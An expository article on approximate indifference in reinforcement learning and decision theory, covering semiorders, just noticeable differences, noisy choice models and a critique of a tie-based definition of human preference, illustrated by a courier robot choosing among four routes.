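# Near-equal rewards and approximate indifference in specifying what an agent optimises

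## Rewards, preferences and exact ties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so the reward function, the rule that assigns the scores, also ranks the agent's options, however close their scores are. A reward function that counts dollars ranks $1,000,001 above $1,000,000, and an agent that maximises it will always take the extra dollar. A person with the same choice may not care which sum they get. Tripathi, Cao and Hayes use this pair of sums in *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning* as an example of options that an agent may regard as equivalent even though the reward function separates them.

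An agent is approximately indifferent when it treats two options as equally good although their values differ slightly. This attitude is common, but it fits badly with the mathematics that decision theory and reinforcement learning share. Decision theory usually represents preferences by numbers, so any difference between the numbers for two options counts as a preference. Reinforcement learning starts with the numbers and derives behaviour from them, so a very small difference can determine everything a maximising agent does.

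### Rewards and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, build the subject on the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). The return G is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

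G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

(Economists often write β for the discount factor, as does *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).) A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s and follows π from then on. An optimal policy, π\*, has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Its values, V\* and Q\*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

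V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V\*(s′)] }

The highest value achievable from a state is therefore the value of the best action there, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state.

Discounting alone produces many close values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which an agent with γ = 0.99 earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A designer who chose γ to make the agent reasonably prompt has also ranked those two journeys, perhaps without having any opinion about the two-step difference.

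### Preference, indifference and utility

Decision theory begins with comparisons instead of scores. A preference relation records how an agent compares each pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* follows the usual practice of taking weak preference as basic. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. Strict preference and indifference can then be defined in terms of weak preference.

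- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

Indifference in this sense means judging two things to be equally good, not just lacking a preference between them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) contrast two people, one who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana and one who cannot rank justice against mercy. For the second person the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is preferable and they are not equally good.

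A classical theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which numbers can represent an agent's comparisons between options, which may be lotteries over outcomes. There are four conditions on the preference relation. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Independence means that mixing the same third option into both options, with the same probability, leaves the comparison unchanged. Continuity means that for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A relation meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), with the utility of a lottery equal to the expected utility of its outcomes.

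Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to get from utilities to the rewards of an MDP. Roughly, putting the same first step in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by the discount factor for that step. Given this condition, a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express the whole preference relation. Their discount factor can vary from step to step, unlike the single γ above.

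The utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are unique only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Multiplying every utility by ten makes every gap between options ten times larger but doesn't change how an exact maximiser behaves. A difference of 0.1 can therefore be called small only once the scale is fixed, and anyone who wants an agent to ignore small differences has to specify a threshold in the units of a particular reward function.

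Now suppose that x ∼ y and y ∼ z, where x, y and z are any options. By the theorem, u(x) = u(y) and u(y) = u(z). Equality of numbers is transitive, so u(x) = u(z), and the agent must be indifferent between x and z.

Suppose a person is indifferent between $1,000,000 and $1,000,001, between $1,000,001 and $1,000,002, and so on for a million steps. If each indifference means that the two utilities are equal, the person must also be indifferent between one million dollars and two million, which hardly anyone is. Economists in particular have long treated transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and defenders of the ordinary theory reply that the person does prefer each extra dollar, but by an amount too small to notice or bother about. On this view, the person seems indifferent only because they fail to discriminate between the sums. That may well be right about some people, but it saves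 the theory by denying that the person is indifferent at all. It doesn't settle how to describe an agent that really does treat sums a dollar apart alike when it chooses.

### Ties and what breaks them

Exact indifference is easy to find in an MDP. Sutton and Barto describe a small grid in which an agent moves north, south, east or west. In one cell, every action earns a reward of 10 and leads to the same place, so all four actions have exactly the same value. In the bottom left corner, moving north and moving east lead to different cells that are equally good, so those two actions also tie.

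Other exact ties are numerical accidents. In an exercise from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the same book, an agent chooses between two loops. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, repeating, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Their returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²), which are equal only when γ is exactly 0.5. At γ = 0.51 the right loop's return is about 1.38 and the left's is about 1.35, so an exact maximiser always goes right. The tie in the special cell, by contrast, holds for every γ because the four actions have identical consequences.

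In either case, maximisation returns a set of best options, which may contain more than one. The Bellman equation fixes the highest value in a state, and one or more actions may reach it. Any policy that gives positive probability only to those actions is optimal, whether it always picks the same one, tosses a coin or alternates. There can therefore be several optimal policies even though the optimal values are unique. When actions tie, something other than the reward has to select one, and this is called a tie-breaking rule. The rule may be a deliberate second criterion, a random draw or an accident of programming. For example, a program that scans a list and keeps the first maximum it finds will always choose the tied action listed first. Indifference gives no guidance about which option to take, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not make it irrational.

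A tie-breaking rule matters only when two options have exactly equal values. If an agent is exactly indifferent between them, any improvement to either one decides the choice. Murphy shows the effect with two actions whose estimated rewards change from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95. One rule takes the higher-scoring action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, to explore. Under this rule, the probability of choosing the second action falls from 95% to 5%. Under a Boltzmann rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward, it falls only from 55% to 48%.

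### Task reward and subjective reward

Textbook reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, which belongs to the task. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the agent's problem and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also insist that the designer's rewards should indicate what the designer truly wants done. The task reward is the reward function that a designer or observer uses to score behaviour.

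The subjective reward is the reward function that describes how the agent itself values its options. It may differ from the task reward, at least when the agent is a person or a machine whose inner workings nobody has specified. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two for people who work alongside robots, using one reward function for the task and a second for the person's interpretation of the first. A subjective reward describes the agent's choices and does not imply that the agent stores or consults such a function. This usage differs slightly from that of Bowling and colleagues, who call goals subjective when the agent doing the maximising also holds the preferences, and objective when a designer holds them.

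In *Breaking the Tie*, a master's thesis that develops the same idea, Tripathi (2023) gives an everyday example. A commuter can stop for coffee at either of two shops, on routes of equal length, with the same drinks at the same prices. One shop plays loud music in the morning, so the commuter goes to the quiet one. If the task reward counts only distance and price, the two shops tie exactly, and the wish for a calm morning breaks the tie. If the route to the quiet shop is slightly longer, the task rewards are no longer equal, but the commuter still goes there. Tripathi interprets this as the commuter perceiving the two routes as equivalent, an interpretation that stops being reasonable if the detour becomes very long.

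The commuter may instead notice the extra distance and think the quiet is worth it. In that case there was never a tie, and the reward function left out the music. The choice of shop is consistent with both explanations.

The word "preference" also has a narrower meaning in this work than in decision theory. Tripathi and colleagues hold that preference exists only where expected rewards are equivalent, since everywhere else the reward function prescribes the correct act and any departure from it is an error. In decision theory, the prescribed choice expresses a preference too, and what Tripathi and colleagues call preference is one kind of tie-breaking rule. Their definition usefully separates the job from the manner of doing it. It also relies heavily on the task reward, because every difference in that function, including one the designer never thought about, becomes part of the job.

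### A courier with four routes

Suppose a courier robot at a depot has a parcel to deliver and four routes to choose from. Under the task reward, the routes have the following expected returns.

| Route | Expected return | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0 |
| B | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 7.0 | 3.0 |

An exact maximiser takes A on every delivery. If roadworks ended and B improved to 9.99, the robot would still always take A, but if B improved to 10.01, it would switch to B every time. Both routes would belong to the best set only if B were at exactly 10.0, and a tie-breaking rule would then choose between them.

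A second robot ignores any difference of up to 0.15, its threshold δ, when it compares two routes. It is indifferent between A and B, which differ by 0.1, and may take either. It is also indifferent between B and C, which differ by the same amount. But it prefers A to C, because A is better by 0.2, and it will not take C or D while A is available. No utility function can represent these three comparisons exactly, because it would have to make A and C equal and also unequal. Decision theorists call a preference relation defined by a numerical value and a fixed threshold a semiorder.

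A robot without a threshold may also take B sometimes. One that followed the Boltzmann rule on these returns would take A on about 36% of deliveries, B on 33%, C on 30% and D on 2%. It favours A over B and takes C nearly as often as B, whereas the threshold robot never takes C. A third robot might take B because it is trying to maximise the task reward but has misjudged the traffic. Sutton and Barto stress that in most problems of interest an agent can only approximate the optimal policy, so errors of this kind are normal. With few deliveries on record, an observer could easily confuse the three robots.

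The threshold robot might be pursuing the task reward coarsely, or it might be exactly maximising a subjective reward that values A and B equally, with some rule for breaking ties. Both descriptions can fit every delivery observed so far and still imply different choices when the robot meets a new set of routes.

Which rewards the designer should write down depends on what the extra 0.1 on route A stands for. If it stands for something that matters, such as fuel, then the robot loses a little of it each time it takes route B, and the designer will want to know how much those losses add up to over a year of deliveries. If the 0.1 stands for nothing, and came from rounding or from a convenient formula for travel time, then 10.0 and 9.9 are more precise than the designer intended. An exact maximiser will still send every parcel down route A, even if the residents of that street would like an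 occasional day without robots.

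## Indifference within a threshold

The courier robot that ignores differences of up to 0.15 follows a model of preference from the 1950s. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, took up the objection that people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities, as they would have to if indifference were transitive. In its simplest form, his model has a utility function u and one positive threshold δ:

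x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Two options tie under this rule when their utilities differ by δ or less, so that the agent prefers neither.

Luce illustrated the threshold with coffee. In the version in *Eliciting the just-noticeable difference* (Dziewulski, 2016), one cup contains n grains of sugar and another contains n + 1. The drinker can't taste a single grain, so they are indifferent between the two cups for any n, but not between black coffee and very sweet coffee. Luce was thinking of perception, but the formula doesn't depend on it. It also describes a robot that reads 10.0 and 9.9 accurately and disregards the difference.

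### The semiorder axioms

A semiorder can also be defined without any numbers. It is a relation ≻ that satisfies three axioms for all options a, b, c and d:

- Irreflexivity: a ≻ a never holds.
- The interval order condition: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- Semitransitivity: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

The threshold rule satisfies all three. No utility exceeds itself by more than δ, which gives irreflexivity. For the interval order condition, take whichever of b and d has the lower utility: both a and c exceed it by more than δ. For semitransitivity, a is more than 2δ above c, and no option d can be within δ of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved a converse in 1958, as Dziewulski recounts. For every semiorder on a finite set there is a utility function that reproduces it with a threshold of 1. (Setting the threshold to 1 only fixes the unit, since dividing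 every utility by δ has the same effect.)

For the courier's routes with δ = 0.15, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, so indifference is not transitive. All three routes beat D. Strict preference, however, is transitive in every semiorder. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, setting d = a in the semitransitivity condition gives a ≻ a or a ≻ c. Irreflexivity rules out a ≻ a, so a ≻ c.

When more than two routes are open, the robot may take any route that no other open route beats. With all four open, it may take A or B. If the city closes A, it may take B or C. An exact maximiser would never take C while B was open, and a robot that valued A, B and C equally would sometimes take C while A was open. An observer who can open and close routes can therefore detect the threshold from the robot's choices alone.

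Comparisons with other options can also reveal how tied options rank. A and B tie, but A beats C and B does not, so A must have the higher utility. A beats C but does not beat B, so B must rank above C. Luce showed that comparisons of this kind always yield a complete and transitive ranking, which here is A, B, C, D. Dziewulski extends the reasoning to longer sequences. Suppose that each option in a sequence either beats or ties with the one before it. Each win raises the utility by more than δ, and each tie lowers it by at most δ. If there are as many wins as ties, the last option ranks above the first. If there are more wins than ties, the agent prefers the last option to the first in a direct comparison.

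Dziewulski interprets the underlying ranking as the consumer's true preference, which they would reveal if they could tell all the options apart. This fits the coffee drinker, who would presumably like the better cup if they could identify it, but it fits the robot less well if the robot can already see that A scores 0.1 more than B and has no use for the difference. In that case, u is just the number the robot's rule applies to.

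### Thresholds that grow with the stakes

A fixed threshold treats a dollar the same way whether the total is a hundred dollars or a million, whereas the sensitivity of human senses depends on the starting level. According to Weber's law, which Ernst Weber derived from experiments with lifted weights in the nineteenth century, the smallest increase a person notices, called the just noticeable difference, is a constant proportion of that level. Dziewulski cites estimates of the required ratio of the new level to the starting level, which range from 1.017 for temperature to 1.25 for bitter tastes, and treats the law as a good first approximation to how sensation works.

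Suppose that an agent prefers x dollars to y dollars only when x is more than 1.02 times y. It will ignore one dollar on top of a hundred, and also $15,000 on top of a million. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

x ≻ y exactly when ln x > ln y + ln 1.02

This is Luce's rule with u(x) = ln x and δ ≈ 0.02. A threshold that grows in proportion to the stakes therefore still produces a semiorder, because the threshold is constant on a logarithmic scale. Luce's general theory uses a function to specify the just noticeable change at each level of utility.

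A proportional threshold needs a meaningful zero, which utilities and returns often lack. With a ratio of 1.015, the courier's routes compare as they did before, since A is about 1% above B and 2% above C. If the designer adds 100 to every return, an exact maximiser and a robot with a fixed threshold of 0.15 both behave as before. The robot with the proportional threshold behaves differently, because A at 110 is now only 0.2% above C at 109.8, so the two routes tie. Multiplying every return by ten changes the fixed threshold's comparisons but not the proportional threshold's. A designer who wants a proportional threshold therefore has to choose the zero of the reward function instead of its unit.

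The threshold may also depend on the option. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, Dziewulski (2018) uses a rule under which the agent prefers x to y when u(x) > u(y) + δ(x). If each option is pictured as an interval from u − δ to u, the agent prefers x when its whole interval lies above the top of y's. These preferences form an interval order, so they satisfy irreflexivity and the interval order condition. They do not always satisfy semitransitivity, which depends on the intervals having a common length.

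### Recovering a threshold from choices

An observer usually sees neither u nor δ. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, gave conditions on consumers' demand under which the preferences it reveals form a semiorder. Dziewulski (2016) works from a finite record of purchases, with one chosen basket of goods for each budget. Any such record is compatible with a large enough threshold, because an agent that never notices a difference may choose anything. Dziewulski therefore assumes that, for some ratio λ above 1, the consumer always notices and prefers a basket enlarged by a factor of λ or more, and then asks how small λ can be.

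Suppose a shopper buys a fruit basket on Monday, when a bread basket would have cost only 90% as much. On Friday, at different prices, they buy the bread basket, when the fruit basket would have cost only 80% as much. An exact maximiser who always wants more would not do both. On Monday they could have bought the bread and something extra for the same money, so they would choose the fruit only if they preferred it to the bread. By the same reasoning, they would choose the bread on Friday only if they preferred it to the fruit.

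Now suppose the shopper has a threshold, with λ = 1.12. On Monday, a bread basket 12% larger would have been just too expensive. On Friday, the shopper could have afforded a fruit basket enlarged by 12% once, but not twice. Each purchase may leave the shopper with a basket up to one threshold worse than another they could have bought, so the threshold can account for fewer than two noticeable enlargements across both purchases. Here there is only one, so the record is consistent. At λ = 1.11 there would be three, one on Monday and two on Friday, making the record inconsistent. The dividing line is √1.25, about 1.118.

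Dziewulski's main theorem generalises this count to any cycle of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the basket chosen at the next purchase in the cycle. For each purchase, the count is the number of times one could multiply that next basket by λ and the shopper could still afford it. The record fits a semiorder with the noticeable ratio λ if and only if, in every such cycle, these counts add up to less than the number of purchases. A computer can check this condition efficiently. The shopper's just noticeable difference, λ\*, is the value of λ below which the condition fails.

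The method also recovers part of the ranking. If the shopper could have afforded an alternative basket enlarged by λ once, the chosen basket ranks above that alternative. If they could have afforded it enlarged by λ twice, they would also prefer the chosen basket in a direct comparison. At λ = 1.12, Friday's purchase shows that the bread ranks above the fruit. If the model is right, the shopper bought the fruit on Monday because the gap was too small to matter to them.

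Dziewulski applied the method to supermarket scanner data on 494 households, with 26 monthly purchase records for each. The purchases of 396 households were inconsistent with exact maximisation. For these households, the median λ\* was about 1.07, which means the typical one could notice when a basket was about 7% larger. The values ranged from 1.004 to 1.456, and about two thirds were no higher than 1.10.

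These figures are a less direct measure of a threshold than a psychologist's. λ\* is the smallest ratio that makes a household's purchases consistent with each other, so a household with a wide threshold and a steady habit for breaking ties could have a λ\* of 1. A household whose tastes changed over the 26 months could have a high λ\* without being indifferent to anything. Dziewulski also proves that the same records always fit a different model, in which the consumer maximises u but makes a consistent error of up to λ in judging which baskets are better, so purchases alone cannot distinguish indifference from error here.

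The critical cost-efficiency index, the most common index of irrational spending, is open to a similar doubt. Economists usually interpret an index of 0.95 as meaning that the consumer wasted 5% of their budget. Using interval orders, Dziewulski (2018) shows that the index equals the inverse of a just noticeable difference, so 0.95 could also describe a consumer who wastes nothing they can perceive and needs a basket about 5% larger to notice an improvement. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) disputes the usual interpretation too, and shows that an agent with less stable preferences can score as more rational than one with more stable preferences. If that is correct, a high score is weak evidence both that a consumer wastes little and that they notice small differences.

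### Rounding

A program that rounds returns before comparing them also ignores small differences, but it doesn't have a threshold in Luce's sense. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 0.5. It treats returns of 10.24 and 9.76 as equal because both become 10.0, although they differ by 0.48. Yet it ranks 9.76 above 9.74, a difference of only 0.02, because 9.74 becomes 9.5.

Rounding keeps indifference transitive, because two options tie only if their rounded values are equal. The rounded return is itself a utility function, so all of the ordinary theory applies to it. The courier robot's routes A, B and C all round to 10.0, so the robot may take C even when A is open.

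Transitive indifference comes with arbitrary edges. If options differ by tiny steps, either they all tie or some neighbouring pair falls on opposite sides of an edge. A finer grid makes the largest ignored gap smaller but has more edges. The position of the edges also depends on the zero of the scale. Returns of 9.74 and 9.76 round to 9.5 and 10.0, so the agent prefers the second. If the designer adds 0.02 to every return, they become 9.76 and 9.78, which both round to 10.0, and the agent no longer prefers either. Under Luce's rule with a fixed threshold, adding a constant to every return never changes a comparison.

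### Noisy choice and noisy thresholds

An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule is easy to mistake for an indifferent one. With only two options, its rule becomes the logistic formula

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(u(x) − u(y))))

where a higher α means less noise. It is the same as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which, as Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, notes, goes back at least to 1929. In that model, each competitor i has a positive strength γᵢ and beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Setting γ = exp(αu) gives the logistic formula.

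At α = 10, this agent chooses A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88% of the time. With a gap of 0.01, it chooses the better option 52.5% of the time, and this rate approaches 50% as the gap shrinks, reaching it only when the utilities are equal. The curve has no threshold, since every improvement, however slight, makes the improved option more likely to be chosen. An agent with an exact threshold δ that tosses a coin between tied options would choose each half the time at any gap up to δ, and would always choose the better one at larger gaps. An observer would need well over a thousand choices to distinguish 52.5% from an even split with any confidence.

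Luce's 1956 theory led to the literature on just noticeable differences, and his 1959 theory underlies much of the work on probabilistic choice. Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* combines the two theories in a model that generalises both.

Rao and Kupper combined a threshold with noise in 1967, in a model of comparisons that can end in a tie. They imagined a judge who estimates the difference between two competitors with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is within a threshold of zero. As Hunter gives it, i beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + θγⱼ), where θ is greater than 1. Substituting γ = exp(αu) and θ = exp(αδ) gives

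P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(u(x) − u(y) − δ)))

This is the logistic formula with δ subtracted from the gap. Exchanging x and y gives the probability that the judge prefers y to x, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With δ = 0.15 and α = 10, the results are as follows.

| Gap | Prefers the better option | Prefers the worse option | Declares a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
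| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

(The row for 0.1 adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) A and B differ by 0.1, and A and C differ by 0.2. The judge most often calls A and B a tie and most often prefers A to C, which is a blurred version of the pattern an exact threshold gives. When the gap equals δ, the judge picks the better option exactly half the time, which matches the usual definition of a just noticeable difference as the change a person detects on half of the trials. As α grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 everywhere except at the threshold, and the model becomes Luce's rule. If δ is 0, there are no ties, and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

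The threshold is much easier to detect when the judge can declare a tie than when an agent has to act. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it would have declared a tie, it will choose A over B about 65% of the time and A over C about 80% of the time. A noisier logistic agent with no threshold (α = 6.2) would choose A at nearly the same rates, 65% and 78%. Declared ties are better evidence of a threshold but not proof, because a model that Davidson proposed in 1970 has no threshold and also produces ties that become rarer as the gap grows.

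### Incomparability

In the theory of semiorders, any pair of options without a strict preference between them counts as a tie. The theory therefore does not distinguish threshold indifference from incomparability, as when a person cannot rank justice against mercy. The usual test is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Any improvement breaks exact indifference, but indifference within a threshold can survive a slight improvement, as incomparability can, so telling those two apart takes more care.

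An improvement smaller than δ can't distinguish a threshold tie from incomparability, because a threshold tie can easily survive it. Even a noticeable improvement may not be enough. For example, B at 9.9 ties with C at 9.8. If C improves to 10.0, the robot notices the change, since 0.2 exceeds the threshold of 0.15. But B is within 0.15 of both the old and new values of C, so B and C still tie. This doesn't make them incomparable, since the robot compares every route on a single scale.

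Two successive noticeable improvements settle the matter, provided that one threshold applies to all the options. Let C⁺ be noticeably better than C, and C⁺⁺ noticeably better than C⁺. Then B cannot tie with all three:

1. Since C⁺⁺ ≻ C⁺ and C⁺ ≻ C, u(C⁺⁺) > u(C) + 2δ.
2. If B ties with C, then u(B) ≤ u(C) + δ.
3. Therefore u(C⁺⁺) > u(B) + δ, so C⁺⁺ ≻ B, and B does not tie with C⁺⁺.

Semitransitivity gives the same result without numbers, because it requires C⁺⁺ ≻ B or B ≻ C when each of the two improvements is noticeable on its own. A noticeable difference between C⁺⁺ and C is not enough.

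Incomparable options can easily fail this test. Suppose someone has to choose between a research post abroad and a teaching post near their family, and has no settled rate for trading pay against closeness. A simple model scores each post on pay and closeness, and counts a preference only when one post is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The research post scores 9 for pay and 4 for closeness, and the teaching post scores 4 for pay and 9 for closeness. The person recognises that raising the teaching post's pay score from 4 to 5 and then to 6 improves it each time, but they still have no preference between the two posts because the research post pays more. They prefer the teaching post only once its pay score reaches 9. Since enough improvement can end incomparability, an agent that begins to prefer the improved option after two steps may still have found the original pair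 incomparable.

An agent that ties B with all three versions of C does not have a single common threshold, but it may have a separate threshold for each option, as in an interval order, rather than treating B and C as incomparable. One option can then tie with a whole chain. Let C, C⁺ and C⁺⁺ be worth 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2, each with a threshold of 0.15, and let B be worth 10.1 with a threshold of 0.5. B is 0.3 above C, which is within B's threshold, and C⁺⁺ is only 0.1 above B. B therefore ties with all three, although all four options are valued on one scale. B might be a route that the robot has rarely travelled and will not favour without a wide margin.

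Improving both options removes this possibility. If B is also made noticeably better, giving B⁺, the interval order condition requires that either C⁺ ≻ B or B⁺ ≻ C, whatever threshold each option has. The two jobs violate this condition because neither the teaching post nor the research post becomes preferable to the other after a small rise in its pay.

The threshold might depend on the pair of options being compared instead of on each option separately. A person may notice a small difference in pay between two offers for the same job, but need a much larger difference to prefer one kind of job to another. No pattern of choices can exclude this, because if every pair can have its own threshold, a single utility scale can reproduce any transitive strict preferences over finitely many options.

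## Subjective rewards that treat near-equal options as ties

A threshold changes how the agent compares scores without changing the task reward. The same agent can also be described with a different reward function, which gives exactly equal values to options that the task reward scores differently. Tripathi and colleagues propose describing people who work with robots this way. They want a robot that sees someone take a slightly worse route to estimate how much that person values each route, and then decide whether to adapt to the choice.

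### The argument from ties

Tripathi and colleagues define preference so that it can only break ties, and they observe that a person may treat close rewards as equal. If such a person takes the slightly worse option, that option must therefore tie with the best one under the person's own reward function. An observer can use this condition to infer a subjective reward, denoted R̂, from the person's choices.

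The conclusion depends on the choice having expressed a preference in the first place, since a slightly worse choice could also be an error. Tripathi and colleagues sort people's rewards into three cases:

- Identical: the person agrees with the task reward, and the robot can adapt to their policy.
- Admissible: the person disagrees with the task reward, but their policy still meets baseline requirements for success.
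- Inadmissible: the person's policy does not meet those requirements, and the robot should not adapt to it.

A person's behaviour is admissible if its cumulative task reward meets a lower bound. Admissibility therefore depends on how much the behaviour reduces task reward, whatever the person's reason for it.

In the thesis, Tripathi states that no preference exists when R̂ equals the task reward, since a preference would have shown up in R̂. But the commuter whose two coffee shops tie exactly can agree with the task reward and still prefer the quiet shop. If that preference lies outside R̂, it can exist even when the two reward functions are identical. Putting it inside R̂ makes the quiet shop worth more to the commuter, so the shops no longer tie. The proposal seems to need the preference to be both inside and outside R̂.

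### Building the reward for a courier

Suppose a person takes over the courier robot's deliveries and chooses route B. The four routes still have expected returns of 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 7.0 under the task reward. Applying the argument to this choice gives a subjective reward as follows.

1. Find the best route under the task reward. This is A, at 10.0, and no other route equals it.
2. Find the shortfall of the chosen route. B is 0.1 below A.
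3. Assume that the courier chose B out of preference. Then R̂(B) = R̂(A), and no route can have a higher value than these two.
4. Fill in the numbers. The simplest way is to raise B to 10.0 and leave the other routes as they are.
5. Leave the choice between A and B to a tie-breaking rule, such as a liking for shade.

The fourth step is a convention. Giving A and B 9.95 each, or 50 each, would also satisfy the condition. C could have any value up to the tied one. Tripathi and colleagues state the condition but give no formula for choosing among these values.

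The same step works in any MDP. Suppose a person takes action b in state s, where the best action is worth V\*(s) and b is worth only Q\*(s, b). Adding the shortfall to the immediate reward for b creates the tie:

R̂(s, b) = R(s, b) + V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b)

All other rewards stay the same. Action b is now worth exactly V\*(s), so the highest value in every state is unchanged. The new reward function makes b optimal without making any other action better or worse.

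Now suppose the courier takes D instead. By the same argument, R̂(D) must equal R̂(A). Raising D alone to 10.0 meets this condition, but it makes D worth more to the courier than B, which is odd for someone who supposedly overlooks small differences. A person who ignores a gap of 3.0 should also ignore gaps of 0.1 and 0.2. Keeping the routes in their original order, with ties allowed, requires giving all four the same value.

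| Route | Task reward | R̂ after the courier takes B | R̂ after D, raising D alone | R̂ after D, keeping the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| C | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| D | 7.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The construction can therefore make a tie out of any choice, however bad. Only the bound excludes D. To admit B and exclude D, it must be above 7.0 and no higher than 9.9, which corresponds to a tolerance ε of at least 0.1 and less than 3.0. A bound of 9.85 would exclude C, and a bound of 9.5 would admit it. The courier's choices can't settle this, because the tolerance describes what the task can afford to lose and the threshold δ describes what the courier overlooks. (Tripathi uses the letter δ for the distance between the bound and the optimum, which is a tolerance in the sense used here.)

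### Setting the bound

Tripathi's thesis is the fullest account of the proposal. Tripathi credits the definition of preference to an earlier note by Cao and Hayes, and Tripathi's web page lists no later paper on the idea. Tripathi sets the bound by running the optimal policy many times in an environment with some randomness and taking the value within which 95% of the returns lie. The person's policy is acceptable if its returns fall within the range that the optimal policy produces.

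For the courier, this makes the bound depend on how variable the deliveries are. Suppose the returns on each route are normally distributed around their expected value, and the bound is the return that 95% of deliveries by route A exceed. With a standard deviation of 1, the bound is about 8.4, which admits B and C and excludes D. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 9.92, so even B fails. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 6.7, and D passes. In an environment with no randomness, every run of the optimal policy would give the same return, so the bound would allow no loss. This is a questionable way to set a tolerance, because heavy traffic can make returns more variable without making a detour matter less. Tripathi describes the bound as very strict and suggests looking for other designs.

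Tripathi tested the method in a small grid game and a driving simulation, using demonstrations made to represent different users. The grid has a goal with a reward of 20, a bonus with a reward of 1, and a bomb with a reward of −3 that ends the game. A user who reached the goal but skipped the bonus was within the bound, while one who hit the bomb was outside it. A third user took a longer path, and their returns partly overlapped with the optimal policy's, so Tripathi kept the runs within the bound and discarded the rest. The policy learned from the remaining runs avoided a risky path around the bomb. In the driving simulation, the method rejected a driver who sped and crashed, and accepted part of the behaviour of one who drove imperfectly without crashing.

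These results show that the bound can catch plain failures. They are weaker evidence about near-ties, since only the user who skipped the bonus resembles someone ignoring a small difference. Discarding individual runs by their returns also favours lucky runs. With a standard deviation of 1 and the bound at about 8.4, the filter would discard about 6% of the courier's deliveries by route B and keep about 9% of those by route D.

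The thesis also leaves out the proposal's defining condition, that the chosen option must tie with the best one. Tripathi infers R̂ by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts a reward function until the policy it produces visits each state about as often as the demonstrator did. This method doesn't require a tie. If the courier always took B, and the method could distinguish the routes, it would give B a higher value than A. It would infer a tie only if the courier took the two routes about equally often. It is still unspecified how to turn the condition of Tripathi and colleagues into a learning algorithm, or whether a tie seen in one place should extend to similar gaps elsewhere.

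### Mistakes, omitted values and intransitive ties

The courier may have taken B by mistake. Tripathi excludes this by assuming that the person has complete knowledge of the environment and that any difference between the two reward functions is due to preference. The assumption is hard to accept for the user who hits the bomb, since the method would first infer a reward that explains the crash and only then reject that reward. A better reply is that a robot deciding whether to adapt may not need to know why the courier chose B. If B lowers the task reward by only 0.1, the robot loses little by going along with the courier, whether they were indifferent or wrong. The reason matters more for predicting what the courier will do next, because a courier who had misjudged the traffic would probably switch to A after seeing an accurate map, while an indifferent one might well stay on B.

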